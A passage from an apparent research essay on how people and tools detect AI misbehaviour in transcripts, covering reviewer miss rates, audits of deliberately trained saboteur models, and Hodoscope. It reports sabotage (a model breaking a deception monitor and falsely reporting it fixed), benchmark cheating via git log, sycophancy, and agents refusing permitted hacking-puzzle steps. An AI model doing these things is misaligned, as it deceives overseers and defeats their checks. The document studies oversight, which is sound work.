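| Probability | 75 people | 73 people |

Balanced feedback (the 50% version) evened out the two kinds of error. People missed fewer blasts in the real work and raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered. Part of this effect may come from blasts being more common, rather than from the feedback itself. In the balanced conditions, a third of the images had a 50% blast rate and the rest had a 20% rate, so blasts made up 30% of all the images people saw instead of 20%.

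Probabilities can also be corrected afterwards, which a bare yes or no does not allow. Epping and colleagues replaced each stated probability p with a new one, f, using

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

The left side and the logarithm on the right are log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero. A positive β raises every probability, and an α above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%. The best-fitting values of α and β come from the images with known answers. With the invented values α = 2 and β = 2.3, an estimate of 36% becomes 76%, while an estimate of 10% becomes only 11%.

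Epping and colleagues applied this correction to each person's answers separately, and then again to the average of nine people's corrected answers. With 20% blasts in the feedback, the results were:

| Labels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine yes-or-no answers combined | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine corrected answers, averaged | about 55% | under 3% |
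| The same average, corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting individuals' answers made them miss more blasts, but it brought their error rates close to those that minimise total errors. The uncorrected error rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. At that sensitivity and a base rate of 20%, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is ln(4)/1.5, or 0.92, which misses 57% of blasts and raises false alarms on 5% of other cells. When evidence of a rare event is weak, an honest estimate of its probability will rarely exceed 50%, so flagging only estimates above 50% will miss most such events.

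The second correction works because nine weak opinions can add up to strong evidence. If the base rate is 20% and someone puts the chance at 36%, what they saw has roughly doubled the odds. If nine people each say 36%, at least partly independently, the true chance is much higher, but their average is still 36%. In one of the datasets, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

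Reviewers could give probabilities instead of flags with little extra effort, and the correction is easy to compute. It is harder to get a set of transcripts with known answers. Epping and colleagues had 116 blasts for this, and few organisations will have 116 confirmed cases of the same kind of misbehaviour. Their base rate was also 20%, far higher than the rates of severe misbehaviour in ordinary coding sessions. They studied a single image task, and users chose which contests to enter.

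The choice of labels also affects any AI judge trained on them. When Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the combined yes-or-no answers, the classifiers missed 24% of blasts, only slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels.

### Planting cases

An organisation can make bad transcripts less rare by planting some among those its reviewers read. This is probably the best-tested remedy, and its record is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. The only one that helped people find rare targets was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among longer stretches without feedback. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the bursts also increased false alarms. For mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states in its title that inserting planted cases,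 or "catch trials", "Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening".

Planting cases should produce more false alarms if it relaxes the criterion without improving sensitivity. Whether the extra catches justify them depends on how long the follow-up takes and how serious the misbehaviour is. Among 1,000 transcripts of which 20 are bad, the lenient reviewer from the earlier example caught five more than the strict one and raised about 230 more false alarms. If a second look takes five minutes, each additional catch requires about four hours of review, which is little time for catching an agent that disables safeguards but a lot for catching one that slightly overstates its work.

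The timing of the planted cases matters because a reviewer's criterion is slow to change. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, one group of novices first worked with feedback, and blasts were rare for a long stretch at the end of that phase. When the feedback stopped and half of the cells were blasts, these novices remained strict, and they were just as strict 120 images later. A reviewer who moves from months of uneventful transcripts to a badly behaved new model might be as slow to adjust, so a burst of known bad cases would be most useful just before the new work begins.

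Planted cases also allow feedback that real ones cannot. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who checked identity documents, notes that nobody would need the screener if the right answer to a real case were already known. It also warns against relying on feedback alone, because telling people that they were right to pass yet another genuine document makes them stricter. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping a balanced set of known cases for feedback and another set, with the same prevalence as the real work, for measuring how much people miss.

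### What vigilance costs

The reviewers discussed so far were trying to do well, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, consider whether reviewers have an economic reason to try. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their argument, people who oversee a reliable AI system spend their effort on outputs that are almost always right, and the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as the system improves. An organisation may then rationally do without oversight, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

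Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise this problem. Suppose an AI system is wrong with probability p, and a worker who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a mistake with probability e. In their simplest example, effort costs the worker e²/2. If the employer pays R for each correct result, extra effort raises the worker's expected pay at a rate of R × p and the cost at a rate of e, so the worker stops at e = R × p. To get an effort of one half, the employer must pay 5 per result when the system errs 10% of the time, 50 when it errs 1% of the time and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Spot checks do not solve the problem, because most of the results checked are correct and the worker could have approved them without reading them. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as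 errors become rarer.

Yin and colleagues again propose planting cases. If a share s of the tasks contain a deliberate error and the worker earns a bonus B for catching one, the worker's optimal effort is s × B, regardless of how reliable the system is. With errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, the effort is one half, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task. The proof assumes that workers know the odds, care only about pay and effort, and cannot tell planted errors from real ones. The last assumption may be the weakest for transcripts, since experienced reviewers could well learn to recognise staged misbehaviour. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real past mistakes where there are enough of them.

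Even a conscientious reviewer has to decide when to stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this as a search in which a reviewer who checks a draft for V minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until the chance that an error remains falls to κ/(c − R), where c is the loss from an error that gets through and R is the effort of repairing one in time, both measured in minutes. With κ at 5, R at 10 and c at 600, this threshold is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best policy is to check each draft for 12 minutes, which misses about 8% of the errors. If 2% do, the best policy is to check for 4 minutes, which misses about 42%. If fewer than 0.85% do, checking is not worthwhile. Even a reviewer who made no mistakes of judgement would therefore show the prevalence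 effect.

Lijo also ran an experiment in October 2026 on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked drafts containing nine financial figures and could look up the source of any figure. It was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and that an error that got through would waste 10 hours. Under those conditions, checking every figure saves time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it checked nothing in three out of four drafts when the rate was 2%, and every figure in every draft when the rate was 10% or more. It seldom checked only some of the figures.

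Lijo then told the model that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The model looked up about seven fewer figures per draft, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the drafts, or three-quarters of those that had contained one. When the model knew the true rate, no wrong figures remained. It corrected every wrong figure whose source it looked up, so it missed errors only because it checked too little. An instruction to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 drafts, the model noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

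The experiment tested only one model, which was told its costs explicitly, and Lijo says the results are not direct evidence about people. They are still relevant to monitoring systems where an AI judge can decide how much of a transcript to examine. Telling such a judge that misbehaviour is very rare may make it search less thoroughly.

### From pictures to transcripts

The main objection to the fourth premise is that most of this evidence concerns pictures. The people in these experiments made hundreds of quick decisions about blood cells, bags or road scenes. A transcript can take 40 minutes to read, and a reviewer can search it for words, reread a passage or ask a colleague.

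There is some evidence that rarity affects how people judge text. In 2018 Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock published an experiment in which people processed 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and were more likely to succeed at 1%. Levari's experiment with research proposals suggests an effect in the opposite direction. But both kinds of text were short, and a malicious email usually contains something specific to notice.

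The stricter criterion seems likely to carry over to transcripts, because it depends on people's expectations and the consequences of their mistakes, neither of which is specific to vision. The laboratory miss rates probably don't apply to transcripts, because they vary widely even among visual tasks, and long texts give a reviewer more chances to catch a problem but also more chances to stop early.

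The effect should also be weaker for reviewers who read only what an AI judge has flagged. In the earlier example, 17% of the transcripts that a strict judge flagged were bad, compared with 2% of the whole collection. The 17% is close to the 20% prevalence in the field experiment, where individuals still missed more than a third of the blasts. In a random sample, only about 2% of transcripts would be bad, but only a random sample can reveal what the judge overlooks. Rarity is therefore most likely to make reviewers miss things in the reading that an organisation most needs them to do.

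## What people overseeing AI have noticed and missed

Many experiments have studied how people work with AI systems and when they trust them too much, but far fewer have studied people whose task is to oversee an AI. The oversight experiments mostly test whether a person can judge a single answer or transcript correctly, which is a different ability from noticing a pattern across many.

### A change that testers sensed and tests missed

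On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, as it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A second account, OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, describes what the company knew before releasing the model. Its tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked it, and the company went ahead with the release.

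A single warm compliment wouldn't show that anything was wrong, so the testers' unease must have come from a change in manner over many exchanges. This suggests that people can notice at least some diffuse patterns. The testers probably also knew the previous version well and could compare the two, which someone reading a queue of transcripts may not be able to do.

The trial's metrics did not reveal the change because they measured the wrong thing. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reports that OpenAI had also given too much weight to short-term feedback when training the update, and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

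The software developer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions. How much weight to give such impressions depends on how often testers have them about harmless updates. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that at least one tester calls the model "off" before 80% of the faulty updates and 40% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, testers would flag 8 faulty ones and 36 harmless ones. That would justify a closer look at each flagged update, but not cancelling them all. A single episode in which the testers were right is not enough to estimate the real rates.

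### Failures that users do not report

Users often give no overt sign that an AI has failed, so they may not report problems that a company's testers miss. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI judge to label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT sessions from 2023 and 2024. The judge found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failures ranged from confident wrong answers to replies that missed what the user wanted, so most were not misbehaviour.

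The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object. In longer conversations, the figure fell to 50%. The labels are also less certain than they look, because two AI models agreed on 94% of cases when they worked from a list of tagged features but on only 86% when they worked from the conversations themselves. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, but most failures were still invisible.

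Each label concerns a single conversation, but the result also matters for detecting patterns by counting complaints. Suppose a fault rises from 5% to 10% of sessions, and one affected user in five visibly reacts to it. Visible reactions then rise from 1% to 2%. Detecting the change by counting reactions would take about 2,300 sessions from before it and as many from after, compared with about 430 of each if the fault could be counted directly. A large company has enough sessions for either method, but more sessions would not have helped with the sycophantic update, because the early users seemed to approve of it.

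### Three saboteurs among five models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test of whether Anthropic's checks on new models would expose one that was working against the company. The researchers prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to avoid detection during the audit. The other two were benign. An AI auditing agent then put the models into staged situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts, and scored each for various kinds of bad behaviour.

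Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model, though the benign models showed some warning signs that auditors would have followed up in a real audit.

On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one that Treutlein and colleagues had trained on the most flagrant examples. Its summary reports did not identify the other two, whose average scores were no worse than the benign models'. Yet the agent had almost always scored the individual transcripts of sabotage correctly. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one, a model had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for signs of deception. The model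 made the program search for nothing, then reported that the program was fixed.

A few terrible transcripts barely move an average. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a benign model's 2,100 transcripts have an average score of 2 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A saboteur behaves the same except in 20 transcripts, which score 10. The saboteur's average is higher by 20 × 8 / 2,100, or about 0.08. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.06, so a gap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. But anyone who sorts the transcripts by score and reads from the top will find the 20 almost immediately.

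The audit asked Bowman to judge each model's behaviour across many transcripts, but he could do this from a few blatant cases, without noticing a weak statistical pattern. The result therefore supports having an AI judge rank transcripts and a person read the worst of them, but provides little evidence about whether people can notice a small difference in rates. It also comes from one expert and five models, and someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32.

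The agent's task was unusually hard because the benign models misbehaved more than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had released. Compared with the released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on averages alone. Bowman's task would have been much harder if a saboteur's every action had looked like an honest mistake. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors would then have to examine something like a model's average performance across tasks, and say they had not seen their agents do this effectively.

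### Judging one transcript at a time

People are less reliable at judging a single, unranked transcript. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked fact-checkers recruited online whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a transcript was suspicious. The transcripts came from three earlier projects. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor secretly tries to get the user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant argues for false answers. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does office work while secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as leaking information.

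| Transcripts | Share that were deceptive | Accuracy of one person | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64% | 78% | 83% | 82% |
| Web of Lies | 67% | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| SHADE-Arena | 67% | 44% | 42% | 58% |

Someone who called every SHADE-Arena transcript suspicious without reading it would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than either the people or the AI model. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether people could tell the deceptive transcripts from the others. People who can't tell them apart would have an accuracy of 44% if they called 32% of them suspicious. People with some sensitivity (a d′ of about 0.75) and a strict criterion would also have an accuracy of 44% if they flagged 19% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the others.

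The labels may also have counted some good judgements as errors. SHADE-Arena labelled a transcript innocent if the agent finished its official task but not its secret one, so a person who noticed a failed attempt to leak information in such a transcript would be marked wrong. Hidden Agenda may instead overstate how well people did, because another AI model wrote most of each innocent conversation and people may have picked up differences in style.

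In SHADE-Arena, people and the AI model tended to miss different things. People caught conduct that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulation on social media. The AI model was better at catching sabotage within routine operations, such as wrong payment amounts, which requires comparing each action with the instructions. People reviewing transcripts may therefore do worst on the dullest material, where an agent could also most easily spread small harms over many sessions.

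Dividing up the reading can make detection worse. In a further test, an AI system split each task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to people and combined the answers. It reached the wrong conclusion on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. The system turned one conversation, in which a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link, into ten questions about gardening and none about the tutor's conduct.

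Xu and colleagues tested single items, and about two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive. Reviewers of ordinary sessions would see far fewer bad transcripts, and the prevalence effect could lead them to miss a larger share. The raters were not specialists, and they did not see the models' private reasoning, which Xu and colleagues withheld because they found it made deception too easy to detect. But people with relevant skills can also miss a great deal. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 94% of developers working on a single long task failed to notice sabotage by their AI coding agent.

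### Checking a verdict that an AI has already given

In a typical monitoring system, a reviewer starts from an AI judge's verdict, and knowing that verdict can change what the reviewer notices. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They then questioned the model and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but it would have reached 75% if they had simply accepted the model's answers when asked directly.

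The people who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Promising a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, which gave people much more time, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check 48 of a model's answers each, with about 20 minutes of online research per answer. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% when they also received the model's suggestions about what to check. The model was right 75% of the time. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes checking a judge's label could likewise become more confident in it without being any more likely to be right.

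These questions were hard for anyone without specialist training, but people also let obvious errors stand. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of its five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw only one. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half read that an AI system had.

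When the mark was too low, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the low mark. The gap was 22% larger if they thought an AI had given it. When the mark was too high, who they thought had given it made no significant difference. Either way, the average teacher's mark was still well over a point from the fair one, which anyone could work out from the list. If reviewers behave similarly, they may be particularly slow to overturn an AI judge that is too harsh, although marking schoolwork is very different from reading transcripts.

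Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. The questions covered many subjects besides deception. People's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model's own answer was right, but by only 5 points when it was wrong, and that smaller rise could be chance.

These experiments all test single items, but uncorrected errors can also distort patterns across items. In the deadline example, a judge that treated talk of time pressure as suspicious wrongly flagged 20% of the good sessions with deadlines and 5% of the other good sessions. If reviewers overturned half of these false alarms, the individual labels would be more accurate, but misbehaviour would still appear to occur in about 15.5% of sessions with a deadline and 4.5% of those without, a gap of 11 percentage points instead of the true 4.

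### Learning from many cases that an AI is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) is the most direct test in this section of whether people notice a pattern in an AI's errors. In it, physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for a fictitious disease. They read that an AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second.

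| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating of the drug, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

The physicians' ratings and treatment decisions followed the AI's labels in both experiments. In the first, they gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others.

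The first experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because 60 patients were too few to show that the labels were worthless. On average, a physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. At a recovery rate of 70%, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so even someone who interpreted the results perfectly would have had little reason to stop trusting the AI if they trusted it at the start.

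The physicians' errors in the second experiment are much harder to excuse as sampling error. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, which gave a margin of error of about 23 points on the drug's effect. Their ratings were around 50 points or more above the correct answer. They may have paid most attention to the patients they treated, 70% of whom recovered, and too little to the untreated ones, who recovered just as often. Transcript reviewers who read mainly what an AI judge flags are in a similar position, because they see few unflagged transcripts for comparison.

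People notice that an AI makes mistakes, but their estimates of how often vary widely. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified samples with advice from a biased AI. Afterwards, 93% of those who had been warned that the AI could err said they had detected errors, compared with 82% of the others. On average, the warned group estimated that 24% of the advice was wrong and the others estimated 21%, with standard deviations of 17 and 15 percentage points. With estimates this spread out, many people must have been far from the true rate, whatever it was. People who judge frequency this roughly could hardly tell a 6% rate of misbehaviour from a 2% one.

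### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied how common misbehaviour was across a set of AI transcripts, or how strongly it correlated with some circumstance, and then measured whether people noticed. Such an experiment would directly test the argument against unaided reading, and it need not be expensive.

Each participant could read 400 short transcripts of about 250 words, half of which mention a deadline. At a minute each, this would take just under seven hours, spread over several days. The experimenters would assign participants at random to one of four sets:

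| Set | Bad transcripts among 200 with a deadline | Bad transcripts among 200 without | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, linked to deadlines | 26 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Rare, not linked | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Common, linked to deadlines | 79 | 53 | 2.8 |
| Common, not linked | 66 | 66 | 0 |

The two linked sets give equally strong evidence of a link, so a perfect reader would do equally well with both. If people noticed the link less often when misbehaviour was rare, the rarity would be the cause. The unlinked sets would show how often people report a link that does not exist, which would help distinguish people who detect the link from people who blame deadlines regardless of the evidence.

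Participants would flag transcripts as they read them, which would let the experimenters measure their sensitivity and criterion for single items. At the end, participants would first answer an open question about when the agent tended to misbehave. The experimenters would then mention deadlines for the first time and ask for the rate of misbehaviour with and without one. The open question comes first because real reviewers have to think of the circumstance unprompted. For half of the participants, misbehaviour should be linked to something that seems irrelevant, such as the programming language, to separate noticing a pattern from expecting one.

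A second group should read the same transcripts, each already correctly labelled good or bad. If only this group noticed the link, the difficulty would be in judging individual transcripts, which better AI judges could largely solve. If both groups missed it, the difficulty would be in remembering and comparing the cases, and even perfect labels would not be enough without some way of counting them.

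If 30% of people report the link where it exists and 10% report it where it does not, detecting that difference would take about 60 people per set, or about 250 in all for the unlabelled group. At the £15 an hour that Xu and colleagues paid, reading time would cost about £25,000 for that group and the same for the labelled group.

Misbehaviour in the rare sets would still be far more common than the severe cases in ordinary coding sessions. If the rate were 3% with a deadline and 1% without, or 2% overall, participants would need about 1,500 transcripts for equally strong evidence. Reading them would take each person about 26 hours, whereas Recchia and colleagues asked their freelancers to do 16 hours of research.

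## Grouping and searching transcripts by machine

Few organisations can ask anyone to read even 1,500 short transcripts, and real transcripts are far longer. A program usually selects which transcripts, or which parts of them, a person sees. Some programs can search only after the reviewer supplies a question. Others sort the material without one and flag patterns for a person to examine. The second kind matters more for weak signals, because the reviewer often doesn't know what to ask.

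### Tools that start from a question

Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs, searches transcripts with "scanners". A scanner takes part of a transcript, such as the agent's messages, and returns a structured result, such as a yes-or-no answer or a count. Some scanners match words and others use an AI judge. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel, and its ready-made scanners look for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model knows it is being tested.

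Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, show how such a search begins. They had agents attempt 40 hacking puzzles ten times each, and the scores were lower than they expected. When they read some of the failed attempts, they found agents declining important steps as "too dangerous". They then wrote a scanner that searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but they saw from the results that models also refused in many other words, so they needed a better scanner.

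In this example people noticed the pattern and the tool helped measure it. Since somebody has to read some transcripts first, Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with cases such as runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, or models that solved hard tasks while failing easy ones. They also recommend taking extra transcripts from rare but important categories. Such a sample is good for finding ideas, but it can't show how common anything is.

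They also mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Its error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. A word search would have found this in seconds, but nobody thought to run one, and researchers discovered the problem only later.

Users of Docent, from Transluce, also typically start from a question. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of agents that try to open files that don't exist. A query selects 100 transcripts, and a language model reads each one separately and describes any such attempt. Another call to the model then groups all 100 answers by cause. This can show that many failures share a cause, which a person reading one transcript at a time might miss.

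But the model that groups the answers is given only the answers, not the transcripts. Suppose reviewers used this method on the 1,000 invented sessions and asked whether the agent had skipped the automatic checks. They would get 28 descriptions of skipped checks, and few would mention how long the checks usually took. To find the pattern, the reviewers would also have to ask, for all 1,000 sessions, whether the checks were slow, and to ask that they would already need the idea that the tool was supposed to help them find.

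The two kinds of tool are no longer strictly separate. Transluce now also offers an agent that can "surface new behaviors", for example by listing the main reasons another agent fails at a test. Inspect Scout's users can ask a language model what changed across a whole collection after a certain date. Reviewers who ask such broad questions don't need to know as much in advance about what to look for, but they leave the AI to decide what is worth reporting.

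An AI judge can fail to recognise misbehaviour in a transcript. SWE-bench tests whether agents can repair real faults in software. Some agents found the official repair and copied it by using git log, a command that lists the changes made to a project. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The judge recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. This is one example, not a measured error rate. The mistake is easy to understand because honest programmers use git log every day.

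### Sorting everything without a question

A tool that proposes patterns has to identify which pieces of text are similar. Most do this with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that divides transcripts into steps, computes an embedding for every step and sorts the steps into clusters. In the simplest version, the k-means algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each step to the nearest one. A language model then reads a small sample of steps from each cluster and names the cluster. Because the language model reads only these samples, the system can cover millions of steps with little compute. Users can also search the full text of every step.

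From the resulting catalogue of what agents do, a reviewer could learn that agents spend a surprising share of their time repeating failed commands. The catalogue is less likely to expose the skipped checks. The command that saves a change looks almost the same with and without the option that switches the checks off, so all these steps would probably end up in one large cluster with a harmless-sounding name. Dar acknowledges that clustering long text is hard, partly because blocks of code can dominate the embedding even when they are irrelevant to the behaviour of interest. Old clusters can also misrepresent new data once agents behave differently.

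### How Hodoscope compares groups

Hodoscope, which Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan released in 2026, also avoids asking a question, but it adds a comparison. Its user divides the transcripts into groups, such as different models attempting the same tasks, and the tool highlights what one group does more than the others. It works on single actions (a tool call and its result) in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why it probably did it. The summary leaves out file names and other details of the project, so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get nearly the same summary.
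2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. An algorithm called t-SNE places every action on a flat map, keeping similar summaries close together. Smaller groups get extra copies of their points at this stage, so that the largest group doesn't determine the layout.
4. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
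5. A person looks at the regions where the difference is large, clicks on points and reads the original actions.

The fourth step uses the formula

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × (sum of f_h(p) over every other group h)

where p is a point on the map, f_g(p) is the density of group g at that point and K is the number of groups. Suppose one model has a density of 0.09 at some point and four others have 0.01, 0.02, 0 and 0.01. The others average 0.01, so the difference is 0.08 and the map shows the region in red for the first model. Regions where a model does less than the others appear in blue.

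A reviewer who prefers a list to a map can have the tool rank the actions. The tool scores each action by taking its distance on the map from the nearest action already on the list and multiplying that by a weight that increases with Δ. Including the distance stops the list from filling with near-copies of the first action, so the reviewer soon sees an action from each distinctive region.

### How quickly it finds misbehaviour

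Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on three collections with over 63,000 actions in total. The first came from Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that someone has removed from a software project, and they compared one model, MiniMax-M2.5, with the others. The second compared GPT-5's behaviour on ordinary coding tasks with its behaviour on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks nobody can pass without cheating. The third compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models on SWE-bench. They measured how far down the list a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed case of misbehaviour, averaged over ten runs:

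| Collection | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Without summaries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench (iQuest) | 3 | 4 | 31 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the number of actions a reviewer had to read by a factor of 6 to 23. Cheating made up 1.1% of the actions in ImpossibleBench, so a reviewer sampling at random would need to read about 91 actions (1/0.011) on average to find one case, which matches the reported figure.

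Comparing groups is the main idea behind the tool, but it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two collections, the list was almost as good when the tool favoured the densest parts of one group's own map. The figure of 62 also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 72. The results are still good evidence that the whole procedure saves reading time.

In the SWE-bench collection, 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions (2%) used git log. Each action looked routine, but together they formed a cluster that a reviewer could pick out within minutes. People already knew about this exploit, so Zhong and colleagues were testing whether the tool would help them find it again.

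On Commit0 they found a new loophole. The test's designers had removed the code from each project but left its history, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. A cluster of actions that searched the history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. After the maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50% to 18.8% and its runs took almost four times as long, as one would expect if it now had to write the code itself. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so 12.5 points is probably two tasks, and some of the drop for any one of these four models could be luck.

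A discovery like this can also improve AI judges, though not always. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters to the instructions of several judges. The weaker judges got somewhat better at recognising cheating on ImpossibleBench. But GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, caught only 58% of the cheating at a 5% false-alarm rate, down from 86%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks. An organisation that gives its judges newly found patterns should check that they haven't become worse at catching other kinds of cheating.

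### What a comparison of groups can miss

The people who built Hodoscope also did the reviewing in these case studies. They needed less than ten minutes for each discovery and opened at most 12 actions, but two of them had helped to create ImpossibleBench and knew what cheating on it looked like. For the ranks in the table, a fixed rule rather than a person decided which actions counted as misbehaviour, so the ranks show how soon a reviewer would see a bad action but not whether they would recognise it. A reviewer who didn't know about the exploit might read a git log command and move on, as the AI judge did.

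Zhong and colleagues point out that the map is also not a significance test. Some region will always be the reddest, even if the two groups differ only by chance, so a reviewer who explains every red region will eventually explain a difference that is just noise.

The map does not show a fault that is equally common in every group. If every model copies the original code equally often, the densities cancel and Δ is zero. At least five models exploited the flaw in Commit0, and the cluster stood out because MiniMax-M2.5 did so most often. To catch a habit that all current models share, the user would need a different comparison, such as an older model or a version of the tasks in which the exploit is impossible. Choosing the groups therefore takes some of the same foresight as choosing a question, although deciding to compare a model with the previous one takes much less than deciding to check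 whether the agent reads the project's history.

Rare behaviour is harder to find this way. Suppose a reviewer applied Hodoscope to the 400 sessions in the deadline example and grouped them by whether the user mentioned a deadline. With 60 tool calls per session, about the average in SWE-chat, there would be 6,000 actions with a deadline and 18,000 without. If each bad session contains one bad action, the map would have six bad points among 6,000 (0.1%) in the first group and six among 18,000 (0.03%) in the second, and the six in a group might not look alike. Zhong and colleagues accept that behaviour found in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. In their own collections, misbehaviour made up at least 1% of the target group's actions, and on Commit0 perhaps one in six, judging by how soon a case turned up in random order. Hodoscope therefore seems best suited to finding patterns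 that nobody has thought of but are fairly common in at least one group.

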